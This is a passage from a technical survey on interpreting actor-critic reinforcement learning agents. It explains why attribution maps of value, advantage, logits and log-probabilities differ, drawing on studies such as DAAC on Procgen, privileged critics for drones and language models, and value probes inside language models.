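The average of r + γV(s′) over possible next states is Q(s,a), so the average of δ is Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) points out that this holds only if V is exact.

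Attributing δ from a recorded transition can reproduce the value map with its signs reversed, a problem that doesn't arise in training. This happens if the program removes a feature from s but keeps the recorded reward r and next state s′, because only V(s) then changes.

For the car that swerves half the time, V(s) is 5.5 with the bonus and the obstacle present. Suppose r + γV(s′) is 7 after swerving, so δ is 1.5, the correct advantage. Removing the bonus from s alone lowers V(s) to −0.5 and raises δ to 7.5, which gives the bonus a score of −6 instead of the correct 0. The obstacle gets +2, which is correct only because the obstacle doesn't affect the return from swerving.

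A correct attribution has to simulate the action again from each altered state. Without the bonus, swerving gives r + γV(s′) = 1, so δ is still 1.5 and the bonus gets an attribution of 0. This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, or a learned model of the environment. It also rules out some ways of removing features. A simulator can delete a car from the road, but it can't blur a patch of pixels, because no simulator state corresponds to the blurred image. Estimating Shapley values for 20 features from 100 random orders takes about 2,000 altered states, and each needs at least one simulated step.

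One step may not be enough, because the environment can be random. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two parts:

δ = A(s,a) + B, where B = r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a).

B measures luck, or how much better the step turned out than expected after a. It averages to zero over repeated tries. Suppose the road is icy and swerving leads to r + γV(s′) = 9 if the car keeps its grip and 5 if it skids, with equal probability. Q(swerve) is still 7 and the advantage is still 1.5, but δ is 3.5 or −0.5. After a skid, someone judging from that step's δ alone would conclude that swerving was worse than the policy's average choice.

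PPO usually replaces δ with the generalised advantage estimate from Schulman and colleagues, which adds up later errors with decreasing weights:

Â = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

This estimate is the one-step error when λ = 0 and the full recorded return minus V(s) when λ = 1. A larger λ makes it depend less on the critic's later predictions, but adds randomness from later steps and the effects of later actions. An "advantage" taken from a PPO training log to explain a single decision may therefore reflect events many steps later.

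Errors in the critic also matter more in an attribution than in training. If the critic overestimates V(s) by e(s), every action's estimated advantage in s falls by e(s). The actor's expected update doesn't change, because the error is the same for every action. But e(s) depends on the input features, so it becomes part of the attribution map, and increasing λ doesn't remove it.

Attributing the action gap avoids this error. With a suitable simulator, the program can try both actions from the same state and subtract the results:

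Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) ≈ [r_a + γV(s′_a)] − [r_b + γV(s′_b)].

Subtracting one action's one-step advantage estimate from another's cancels V(s), so only errors in the value estimates at the next states remain. This takes two simulated steps per altered state, and more in a random environment, but it provides an action gap for a PPO agent without further training.

An exact advantage also helps when designers speed up learning by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ might measure how close the agent is to its goal. Schulman and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, this lowers both V(s) and Q(s,a) by Φ(s) and leaves the advantage unchanged. Unlike the maps of V and Q, the map of the advantage would therefore not depend on the designers' choice of Φ.

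### Learning the advantage directly

If no simulator is available, one can train a network to output the missing quantity. The most familiar method is to freeze the policy and train a new Q-network on recorded steps, with r + γ Σ_b π(b|s′) Q(s′,b) as the target for Q(s,a). Subtracting the state value from the new Q-values gives the advantage. Some agents, such as DAAC, an actor-critic agent with a separate value network, learn to output an advantage alongside the policy.

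The advantage is harder to learn on its own than V or Q. An agent can learn V and Q by bootstrapping, which means using a prediction for the next state as part of the target for the current one. Pan and colleagues show with a small counterexample that this doesn't work for the advantage. From state s, moving up and moving down lead to different states, with no immediate reward. Each of these states has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in the upper state and 0 in the lower one.

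If the policy moves up half the time, the advantages in s are +0.5 for moving up and −0.5 for moving down. Each next state has only one action, and an action with no alternatives always has an advantage of zero. The immediate rewards from s are also zero, so a target made from the immediate reward and the next state's advantage is the same for both actions, and information about the later reward never reaches s. State values carry this information back to s because they are 1 and 0 in the two next states. Tang and colleagues use this property of state values in VA-learning, which bootstraps V and A together.

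Direct Advantage Estimation, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, divides a recorded return among the actions that produced it. It trains two outputs, Â and V̂, to minimise the average of

[ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − Â(sₜ,aₜ)) + γⁿ V_target(sₙ) − V̂(s₀) ]²,

where t runs from 0 to n − 1 and V_target is an earlier estimate of V. If an action brought more reward than usual, Â can account for the extra, which leaves V̂ with less unexplained variation to fit.

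The method also requires the advantages in each state to average to zero under the policy. To ensure this, the advantage can be computed from a network's output f as Â(s,a) = f(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) f(s,b). Unlike the standard dueling network, this formula subtracts an average weighted by the policy, so Â has the usual meaning of an advantage.

In a test environment with 128 states and known advantages, Â closely approximated the true values, while the generalised estimate stayed noisy until the policy became nearly deterministic. Pan and colleagues then compared PPO agents trained with each estimate on 49 Atari games. With the standard network, Direct Advantage Estimation gave a better average score over training on 32 games and a worse one on 10, and on the remaining 7 the scores were too close to tell which was better. These results make it more plausible that the advantages were accurate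 on Atari, but they don't prove it, because the true values there are unknown.

The original method needs a fixed list of actions and data from the policy under study. It can't determine the advantage of an action the policy never takes, and it has little data on rare ones. Those are often the alternatives people want to ask about. Pan and Schölkopf's version can learn from another policy's data if that data covers the relevant situations, but it has to learn a third output for the luck term B, which requires a model of what can happen next. Their earlier version predicted whole observations, which took a lot of computation for images, while the new one predicts a compact summary. On 47 Atari games, the new version performed about as well as Rainbow DQN, a strong older agent, with 10% of the data.

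Their agent also has a memory of earlier observations, actions and rewards, so a map over the current screen would leave out whatever part of the advantage comes from that memory.

An output trained after the agent's own training has ended estimates how good the policy's actions really are. It can't show what the agent's original critic computed, and it may rely on different features than that critic did.

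### When log-probabilities measure the advantage

If there is no usable critic and no way to train one, the policy's log-probabilities may still carry the same information. This works for entropy-regularised policies, which training rewards for staying random as well as for collecting reward. In each state, the ideal policy of this kind maximises

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − α Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

where the second term is α times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and α sets how much randomness is worth. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. This means that Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) has the same value for every action. Calling that value V_soft(s) gives

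log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V_soft(s)) / α.

Since the probabilities must sum to 1, V_soft(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/α). In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) derive a more general version in which training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy instead of rewarding randomness.

V_soft is larger than the ordinary average of the Q-values, because it includes the entropy term. The log-probabilities are therefore never positive, even for the best action. Subtracting their average recovers advantages that average to zero:

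A(s,a) = α [ log π(a|s) − Σ_b π(b|s) log π(b|s) ].

For the car with Q-values of 4 and 7 and α = 1, the policy swerves with probability 0.953. The formula gives swerving an advantage of 0.14, which matches its Q-value of 7 minus the policy-weighted average of 6.86. In a longer task, the Q-values also include the entropy bonuses from later steps.

Attributing the log-probability has the same saturation problem as attributing the probability. Removing the obstacle lowers the log-probability of swerving from −0.05 to −1.31, so the obstacle's attribution is 1.26. The log-odds of swerving against driving straight fall from 3 to −1, so attributing the log-odds gives the obstacle the full 4 units of the action gap.

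The identity fails for any policy that isn't optimal for its own Q-values. The car that swerves half the time has a constant log-probability, so the obstacle gets a score of 0 for the log-probability even though it gets 2 for the advantage. The roadside cone raises the log-probability of swerving by 0.59 without changing either Q-value.

A PPO or A3C agent can easily be in the same position, because training may stop before the policy reaches the optimum, and the entropy bonus is often tiny. *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* uses an entropy weight of 0.001 on Atari. If the identity held with α = 0.001, an action that was better by 0.04, the average gap in Seaquest, would be e⁴⁰ times as likely as the runner-up, so a policy that still picked the runner-up one time in ten couldn't satisfy it. The identity is more likely to hold for SAC agents, because their training pushes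 the actor towards the optimum, but they also have Q-values to check it against.

The identity is also popular for language models, where each action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers often train these models to earn reward while staying close to a reference model. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for the optimal model π*:

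A*(s,a) = β log π*(a|s) − β log π_ref(a|s),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) applies this to a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In an example with deliberately introduced errors, the scores picked out the tokens in the false statements.

*Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the tokens with the largest DPO scores early in training overlap only partly with those at the end. In a separate run with the paper's own learned token weights, the overlap between the early and final top 20% was 33.6%, compared with about 20% by chance. Two rankings that differ this much can't both be close to the optimal model's advantages, so a DPO score from an arbitrary checkpoint is weak evidence about those advantages.

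### Why a single logit is a poor substitute

Attributing the chosen action's logit directly can be misleading, because each logit equals log π(a|s) + c(s), where c(s) can be any function of the state. The softmax removes c(s), so this term affects neither the agent's behaviour nor its training through the action probabilities.

An ideal entropy-regularised policy chooses actions with the same probabilities whether its logits equal Q(s,a)/α or (Q(s,a) − V_soft(s))/α. In the first case, an attribution map of one logit would include everything that makes the state valuable, but in the second it would leave much of that out.

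Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the same argument about image classifiers and conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a classifier so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of a late layer. The class probabilities stay the same, but Grad-CAM maps of the logits change. The alteration was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that separate training runs may also produce equivalent models with very different logits.

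Subtracting another logit, or the policy-weighted average of all the logits, avoids this problem because c(s) cancels. For an ideal entropy-regularised policy, the first difference is the action gap divided by α, and the second is the advantage divided by α. Even if the policy isn't ideal, both differences still describe its preference between actions, which a single logit doesn't.

### DeltaTrace and counterfactual credit

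A recent attribution method for language models shows how easy it is to confuse support for a response with its advantage. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model gives a particular response by measuring how the log-probability of that response changes when words in the prompt are masked. The method runs the model twice on the same stored response, once with the original prompt and once with an end-of-text marker in place of each selected token, and divides the difference in log-probability among those tokens.

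The method works backwards through the network, as a gradient calculation does, but it replaces each gradient with the average slope between the two runs. This avoids the saturation problem. For f(x) = min(x, 1), the average slope between x = 0 and x = 3 is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives the correct credit of 1. The scores therefore add up to the measured change in log-probability. In tests of seven methods on the language model Qwen3-8B, masking the tokens that DeltaTrace ranked highest made the response's log-probability fall soonest on 10 of 13 tasks.

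Liang and colleagues connect this to reinforcement learning in an appendix. They take the return after an action, subtract the return after an alternative action drawn from the policy, and average over the alternatives. If the same policy chooses all later actions, the result is Q − V, the advantage. They present this as a target for extending their method but haven't tested the extension.

DeltaTrace doesn't compute an advantage, because it changes the prompt and keeps the response fixed, while an advantage compares different responses to the same prompt. Its scores are also in units of log-probability, not reward. Subtracting the DeltaTrace scores of two candidates for the same next token gives an attribution of their log-odds. These log-odds measure the action gap only if the model satisfies the identity for entropy-regularised policies.

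Attributing a real advantage would require sampling and grading new responses for every masked prompt, and the scores could have the opposite sign to DeltaTrace's. Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly 75% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.25. Masking a crucial number in the question reduces the success rate to 0, but the stored answer still earns 1 if the grader uses the original question, so its advantage rises to 1. The number gets an advantage score of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, because it raises the average reward that the answer is compared with. DeltaTrace would probably give the number a positive score, because it makes the correct answer more likely.

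## Why a critic encodes information the policy does not use

Predicting reward usually takes more information than choosing an action. The number of steps left in a game level changes the agent's expected return, but it rarely changes which way the agent should move. A critic therefore learns to detect features that a good policy can ignore, and an attribution map of the state value V will highlight them even if the attribution method works perfectly.

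Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this the policy-value representation asymmetry. They studied it in Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels from a random seed, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

### Two Ninja levels that open the same way

In the Procgen game Ninja, the agent must reach a goal that is always to its right. It gets a reward of 10 at the goal and nothing before that. Raileanu and Fergus compare two levels whose first screens show the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, one on a black background and the other on blue. The best action on both screens is to move right. But a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one, and the first screen doesn't show where the level ends.

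With the discount factor of 0.999 that they used in training, the values of the two screens are

V(black) = 10 × 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76

V(blue) = 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51.

To predict both values correctly, the critic has to distinguish the two screens, which differ only in their backgrounds. The background has no effect on the reward, but it identifies a level that appeared many times in training, much as the wall at the end of a CoinRun level indicates that the coin is near. The PPO agent in this example estimated a higher value for the black screen.

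Suppose a critic has learned both values exactly, and someone explains its value for the black screen using the blue screen as the reference input. The background then gets the whole difference of 0.25, and the bombs and the platform get 0 because they are the same on both screens. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values would be 7.86 and 6.05, and the background would get 1.81, but moving right would still be the best action. The brightness of the background in a value map therefore depends partly on the discount factor that the designers chose for training.

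The advantage can be much less sensitive to the length of the level. If the agent otherwise plays perfectly and doing nothing only delays the goal by one step, the Q-value of doing nothing is 0.999 × V and its advantage is −0.001 × V. This advantage is −0.0098 in the black level and −0.0095 in the blue one, so the advantages differ about a thousandth as much as the values do. Raileanu and Fergus also found that the true advantages of doing nothing were nearly equal in the two levels, as were the agent's estimates of them.

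This doesn't work for every action. An action that ended the level at once without a reward would have a Q-value of 0 and an advantage of −V, which is −9.76 in one level and −9.51 in the other. The background would get −0.25, as large a share as in the map of V, because the action loses the future reward and the size of that loss depends on the level.

### Evidence that critics memorise levels

During a successful Ninja episode, the true value rises by about 0.1% per step, so its graph over a few dozen steps is almost a straight line. The values predicted by a PPO agent trained on 200 levels nearly followed a line like this, and Raileanu and Fergus show similar examples from CoinRun, Climber and Jumper. Most screens don't show how far away the goal is, so the agent must have learned the lengths of its training levels. An agent trained on 10,000 levels, which are much harder to memorise, didn't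 produce the line. In three of the games, agents trained on more levels also predicted values for opening screens that varied less between levels.

Raileanu and Fergus then looked at whether agents with more accurate value predictions do worse on new levels. For each game they trained six PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. In most games, the agents with less accurate critics (higher value loss) scored better on new levels. This correlation alone doesn't show that an accurate critic harms the policy, because the number of training levels could explain both the higher loss and the better scores. Training on more levels makes memorising harder, which raises the value loss, and exposes the agent to more variety, which helps it on new levels.

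A better test is to keep the levels fixed and change the network. Raileanu and Fergus did this with DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), which has separate policy and value networks. The policy's training signal is sparse and noisy, so it is difficult to learn useful features from pixels with that signal alone. Many agents therefore also train the same features to predict V. In DAAC, the policy network has a second output that predicts the advantage instead, so the value loss never changes the policy network's weights.

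The main comparison is with PPG (phasic policy gradient), which trains the policy and trains the policy network to predict values in separate phases. All agents trained on 200 levels of each game, and the scores are percentages of PPO's score, averaged over the 16 games.

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

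PPG does better on the training levels and DAAC does better on new ones, as we would expect if predicting V makes a policy network learn features specific to its training levels. DAAC's lead of 10 points on new levels is unlikely to be chance, since there were ten training runs of each agent and the standard deviation between runs was about 6 points. However, DAAC scores higher on new levels in 11 games and PPG in 5, including a clear win for PPG in StarPilot (47.2 to 36.4 in the game's own points). In Ninja, the game that motivates the argument, they nearly tie at 6.8 and 6.6.

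IDAAC adds a discriminator, a network that receives the policy network's features for two screens from the same episode and tries to tell which came first. The policy network learns features that make this impossible, which should remove information about how many steps are left in the episode. The gain of 1.4 points over DAAC is too small to be strong evidence that this helps.

PPG and DAAC differ in several ways, so Raileanu and Fergus also changed one part of DAAC at a time. In one variant the policy network predicted V instead of the advantage, and in another a single network predicted the policy, V and the advantage. DAAC beat both variants in most games. It beat them on the training levels too, so predicting the advantage seems to do more than prevent memorising. Raileanu and Fergus have no firm theoretical argument for why it helps, but they suggest that the advantage may be harder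 to predict by memorising how much of an episode is left, or may depend more on the real state of the game than on how the screen looks.

DAAC's value network still produces the almost straight line, while its advantage predictions show no clear trend over the episode. A value map of DAAC could therefore highlight the background even though the policy network was built to avoid learning from it. The map would accurately describe the critic, but a reader who concluded that the agent had overfitted to backgrounds could be wrong.

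Raileanu and Fergus took 1,000 screens from training levels, made ten versions of each with different backgrounds, and measured how much the agents' outputs changed. DAAC's advantage predictions changed less than PPO's value predictions, although advantages are usually smaller numbers to begin with. The action probabilities changed by similar amounts in all the agents. Raileanu and Fergus call this comparison inconclusive because some Procgen actions do the same thing. In Ninja, two actions move the agent to the right, so a policy can shift probability from one to the other without behaving differently. Anyone attributing the policy in such a game should first add up the probabilities of equivalent actions.

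### The assembly line

The actor and the critic can need entirely different features. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. A correct decision earns more than a mistake. The episode ends early if the agent accepts a defective part, and otherwise ends after the last part.

The actor only needs to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. The critic needs the number of parts left, because each one is a chance to earn more reward. If the actor had only the critic's information, it couldn't distinguish good parts from defective ones. Garcin and colleagues point out that its best policy would then be to reject everything, which at least keeps the episode going.

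To see how this affects an attribution, suppose a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0, there is no discounting and the agent never makes a mistake. With n parts left, including the current one, V is n whether or not the current part is defective. Q(reject) − Q(accept) is −1 for a good part, because rejecting it loses one reward, and n for a defective part, because accepting it loses all n rewards.

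The table gives the Shapley values for a defective part with five parts left. The reference input is a good part with two parts left.

| Output | Credit to parts left | Credit to the defect |
|---|---|---|
| V | 3 | 0 |
| Q(reject) − Q(accept) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Probability of rejecting | 0 | 1 |

The map of V gives no credit to the defect, which alone determines the agent's decision. Attributing the action gap corrects most of this, but a quarter of the credit still goes to the number of parts left. The same effect occurs with the Ninja action that ends the level. Accepting a defective part is a worse mistake when more parts are left, but the right decision is the same with two parts left as with five. Only the attribution of the policy gives no credit to that number.

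### What changes when the networks are separated

Garcin and colleagues tested whether trained agents specialise in this way. They compared PPO agents whose actor and critic share a trunk with PPO agents whose actor and critic are separate networks, again on Procgen with 200 training levels per game. For each network, they estimated the mutual information between its features and several other quantities, which is how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about each quantity. The table shows how these estimates change from the shared trunk to the separate networks.

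| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one screen to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of these changes match the assembly line. The critic's features become more specific to individual levels and carry more information about how the game unfolds over time, while the actor's features focus on actions. The separate networks also scored better on both training levels and new ones. Their extra parameters don't explain this, because they still outperformed a shared network with four times as many.

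Level information in the actor matters because it limits how well the policy is guaranteed to generalise. Garcin and colleagues show that the average return on the training levels can exceed the average over all levels by at most

√(2D² × I / |L|),

where I is the information that the actor's features carry about the level, |L| is the number of training levels, and every state value lies between −D/2 and D/2. For 200 levels and values of up to 10, this comes to 2√I. Reducing I by 20% lowers the limit by about 11%. The true difference may be well below the limit, so the formula doesn't predict how much a particular agent will improve.

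The 37% increase in the actor's value information is surprising because the value loss no longer reaches the actor. Garcin and colleagues found that the increase comes from the screens the agent sees, which contain more value information when the networks are separate. The actor extracts about the same share of that information, 89% with a shared trunk and 90% with separate networks. The screens contain more because the critic influences which actions training reinforces, and therefore which situations the agent gets into.

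Subtracting a baseline leaves the actor's expected gradient unchanged, but PPO's advantage estimates also include the critic's predictions for later states. Errors in those predictions can bias the policy. When Garcin and colleagues trained the critic with an extra objective that arranges its features by differences in value, the agent tended to visit screens that held even more information about value, and generally performed worse.

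A feature in a value map may have shaped the policy during training even if the policy doesn't respond to it now. But a map of the finished critic is weak evidence of this influence, because earlier versions of the critic guided most of the policy's updates. Attributing copies of the critic saved during training is a better way to investigate it.

The results also cast some doubt on the explanation for why DAAC works. Garcin and colleagues added advantage prediction to actors that were already separate from their critics, and it did not noticeably affect performance. DAAC may therefore help mostly because it keeps the value loss away from the policy. Raileanu and Fergus had argued that separation isn't enough, citing earlier experiments in which fully separate networks learned very badly, but Garcin and colleagues got good results from separate networks without advantage prediction. This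 may be partly because their critic made nine passes over each batch of data and their actor made one, the same settings that worked best for DAAC.

Value information isn't always bad for an actor. PPG trains its policy network to predict values and still performs well. According to Garcin and colleagues, this works because the value training uses large, varied batches of data, which favour features that predict value in every level. An actor and a critic can therefore share some of the features in a value map. In Ninja, these might include a bomb directly ahead, which lowers the expected return and also means the agent needs to jump. The map doesn't distinguish these shared features from the background.

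### Critics with inputs the policy never receives

With a privileged critic, some of the highlighted features can't have influenced the action, because the policy never receives them. This design dates from 2018 and is common in robotics, where developers train in a simulator that provides the exact state of the world and then deploy the policy with only a camera or other sensors.

In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) train a drone to catch another drone within ten seconds. The pursuer's policy receives its own previous action and a 64 × 64 camera image that shows distances and marks the evader. Its critic receives 64 numbers from the simulator, including the positions of both drones, their propeller speeds, and a label for the evader's behaviour in that episode. The evader hovers,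 flies in a circle or a figure of eight, or reacts to its surroundings.

Suppose the pursuer has a 90% chance of catching a hovering evader and a 50% chance of catching a reactive one, and what it has seen so far fits both equally well. If V is the chance of a catch, the critic outputs 0.9 or 0.5 depending on the label. The average is 0.7, so the hovering label gets a score of +0.2. But the pursuer doesn't know the label, so it acts the same way in both cases.

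It is possible to remove the privileged inputs from such a map. Let h be everything the policy has observed and done so far, and s the true state of the simulator. Then

V(h) = E[V(s,h) | h],

so averaging the critic's output over the states that are consistent with h gives the return to expect from the policy's own point of view. In the example this is 0.7. Attributing V(h) divides that forecast among the inputs that the policy really has. The average has to respect what the pursuer has seen, so this requires conditional replacement. The result is still a forecast, however, and doesn't explain the choice of action.

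A privileged critic can also omit things that matter to the policy. Many of these critics receive the true state but not the history, and Baisero and Amato proved in 2022 that the value of a state is then generally not well defined. If the evader is hidden behind a wall, a pursuer that saw it go left will search on the left, while one that was facing the other way has to guess. The simulator's state is the same in both cases, but the expected returns differ. If the chances of a catch are 90% and 50% and both cases are equally common, a critic that sees only the state can do no better than predict 70% for both. Its attribution map gives no credit to what the pursuer remembers, although that memory raises the chance of a catch by 40 percentage points.

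Louette and colleagues solve this by giving the critic the true state and the policy's memory, which is its network's summary of past observations. They prove that this gives the same values as using the full history. The critic's loss doesn't alter the memory, so the memory contains only what the policy has learned to keep. In the arena with a wall, where the evader can hide, this critic led to slightly better results than one that received only the state.

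In this system, the camera image affects V only through the policy's memory. The critic already receives the evader's exact position as numbers, so it may hardly need the image, while the policy needs the image to find the evader. Neither a faint patch nor a bright one in a map of a privileged critic is therefore good evidence of whether the policy uses that part of the image.

### Extra information for a language model's critic

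Developers now use privileged critics for language models too. Here the model is the actor, the state is a problem plus the solution written so far, and V is the probability that the finished solution will be correct. Estimating V for a half-finished proof requires assessing whether the approach is sound, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by showing the critic two other attempts at the same problem, labelled as correct or incorrect, with one of each if possible. If all the other attempts failed, the critic gets two failed attempts and the correct answer. The actor sees only the problem and its own text. The extra material never includes the attempt under evaluation, so it doesn't depend on the next token, and the critic's output is still a valid baseline.

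The researchers compared the critics' predictions with the average result of 256 sampled continuations from each point in a solution. Near the end of a solution, their critic's mean squared error was about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for an ordinary PPO critic. The actor also improved. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, it averaged 50.3% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.5% for ordinary PPO. Without the labels on the other attempts, accuracy was only 44.1%.

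These extra inputs, the other attempts at the problem, don't change the true value of a partial solution, whereas the label for the evader's behaviour changes the true expected return because a reactive evader is harder to catch. The model writes each attempt independently, so once the problem and the partial solution are fixed, the chance of success is the same whatever happened in the others. With a fixed policy and independent attempts, seeing the other attempts therefore doesn't reduce uncertainty about the result, although Liang and colleagues describe the benefit that way. The benefit has to come from making the value easier for the critic to estimate.

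A value map over everything this critic reads could give a high score to a line in another attempt that the actor has never seen. For the drone's critic, such a score at least identifies a fact about the world that affects success. Here it shows how the critic reached its estimate, perhaps by checking the partial solution against a correct one. The words of the problem might receive low scores, even if the actor relies on every one.

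### Value information inside a language model

Other researchers read the value from the actor instead of using a separate critic. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict how often the model will solve a given problem. The probe uses activations from the end of the problem and the end of the model's reasoning, along with measures of how uncertain the model was about each token.

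The probe was compared with a separate critic as large as the actor, on four models and five datasets that cover mathematics, coding, tool use and following instructions. The probe's predictions correlated better with the true success rates in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and had a lower average error in 16. For Qwen3-4B on one mathematics dataset, the correlation was 0.87 for the probe and 0.68 for the critic. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because the critic read only the problem while the probe also had access to one of the model's attempts. Activations from the reasoning were the probe's most useful input, and those from the problem alone were much less useful.

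When the probe supplies the baseline in training, the baseline for a response must not depend on that response. The program therefore samples two responses to each problem and calculates the baseline for each from the activations of the other. A variant that used a response's own activations averaged 40.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1% for the full method. Because the baseline comes from the other response, attributing it to explain why a response got a low advantage in training will produce a map that highlights words in that other response.

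A map of the probe's output reflects the actor more closely than a map of a separate critic's output, because the probe's output is computed through the actor's own layers. But a linear probe can detect any linear pattern in the activations that predicts success, whether or not later layers use it. For example, a model's activations may encode that a problem is long and unusual, which predicts failure, even if this doesn't affect what the model writes next.

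In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) provide some evidence that actors do use value information. They motivate their search with the formula for entropy-regularised policies, which is a weak reason to expect V inside the actor because V cancels when the policy compares actions. Their experiments are more informative. They trained a probe to predict success from one layer's activations, which they call neurons, and ranked the neurons by the weight the probe gave them. Less than 1% of the neurons predicted success about as well as the whole layer.

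The researchers then set the top 1% of these "value neurons" to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Doing this in layer 2 reduced accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 75.2% to 37.0%. Accuracy was 77.0% when they zeroed a random 1% instead, and 76.4% when they zeroed the neurons most useful for predicting the next token. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 percentage points, so the damage was largely confined to reasoning.

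Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Their method may pick neurons with unusually large activations, which could be important for other reasons, and they haven't shown that probes trained on different samples would pick the same ones. In layer 3, zeroing neurons chosen by Wanda, a general method for finding important parts of a network, also reduced accuracy by 27 points, compared with 62 for the value neurons. A neuron can also carry several kinds of information, and setting it to zero removes all of them. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model needs these neurons, but possibly for something other than their prediction of success.

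## Testing whether the policy uses what the critic responds to

A value map alone can't show whether the policy responds to a highlighted feature, so finding out takes experiments on the agent. A reasonable procedure has three steps:

1. Map V and the log-probability of the chosen action separately, with the same method and reference input, and note which features stand out only in the map of V.
2. Change one of those features and measure how much the action probabilities change.
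3. Run the agent in an environment where the feature and its usual companions come apart, and watch what the agent does.

### Separate maps of the value and the policy

The two maps need to use the same method and reference input, because otherwise they could differ for reasons unrelated to the actor and the critic. Greydanus and colleagues meet this condition with their blurring scores by comparing V and the policy's logits after the same blur.

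The units still differ, because V is an amount of reward and a log-probability isn't, so equal brightness in the two maps doesn't mean equal importance. One solution is to compare each region's share of the total absolute score in each map. If the background's share is 40% in the map of V and 2% in the map of the policy, it is a good candidate for the second step. These shares should come from many screens, because the result from a single screen can be accidental.

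In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) made both maps for PPO agents that play Starpilot, a Procgen game with small, fast enemies and projectiles. They took the absolute gradients of V and log π(a|s) with respect to the pixels, scaled each map by its 99th percentile, and marked every pixel above 0.1. They then calculated sparsity, the fraction of pixels left unmarked.

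The value maps covered large parts of the scene at every image resolution, while the coverage of the policy maps depended on the network. In Impoola, a network that averages each feature over the whole image, the policy maps marked about 28% of the screen at 64 × 64 pixels and 18% at 112 × 112 (sparsity of 0.72 and 0.82). At the higher resolution, they marked mostly the agent, nearby enemies and projectiles. In Impala, the standard network, the policy maps stayed diffuse on new levels.

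The value maps changed little at the higher resolution, so a higher resolution doesn't seem to make every gradient map sparser. The actor and critic in these agents share an image encoder, so their maps can differ even when both outputs come from the same features. Trumpp and colleagues consider the broad value maps unsurprising, because V assesses the whole situation. But sparsity only measures how much of the screen a map marks, so two equally sparse maps could mark entirely different objects. The study also examines only one game in this way.

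Another approach is to build the maps into the agent. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) present Mask-Attention A3C in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network has a shared feature extractor, followed by separate policy and value branches. Each branch calculates its own mask, which assigns every position a number between 0 and 1. The branch multiplies its features by this mask before computing its output, so positions where the mask is near 0 contribute almost nothing.

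The two masks often highlighted different things. In Ms. Pac-Man, the value mask covered the whole screen at the start and shrank as the agent ate the pellets and V fell. The policy mask highlighted the area around Pac-Man in one frame and the remaining pellets in another. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for oxygen, the policy mask highlighted the oxygen gauge when it was low and stopped after the submarine refilled.

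Itaya and colleagues tested whether the policy mask matters by replacing every mask value M with 1 − M in the trained agent. The table shows average scores over 100 episodes.

| Game | Normal mask | Inverted mask | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314 | 194 | 248 |
| Space Invaders | 19,213 | 420 | 142 |
| Seaquest | 6,702 | 281 | 83 |

The policy depends on its mask, but inverting the mask also amplifies everything it normally suppresses. This gives the later layers inputs that did not occur in training, which alone might make the scores collapse. A better test of whether the highlighted positions are the important ones would be to dim them and compare the result with equal dimming elsewhere.

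Inverting the value mask would show nothing about the trained agent's behaviour, because the mask's output goes only to V. The agent would play exactly as before, whatever the mask highlighted.

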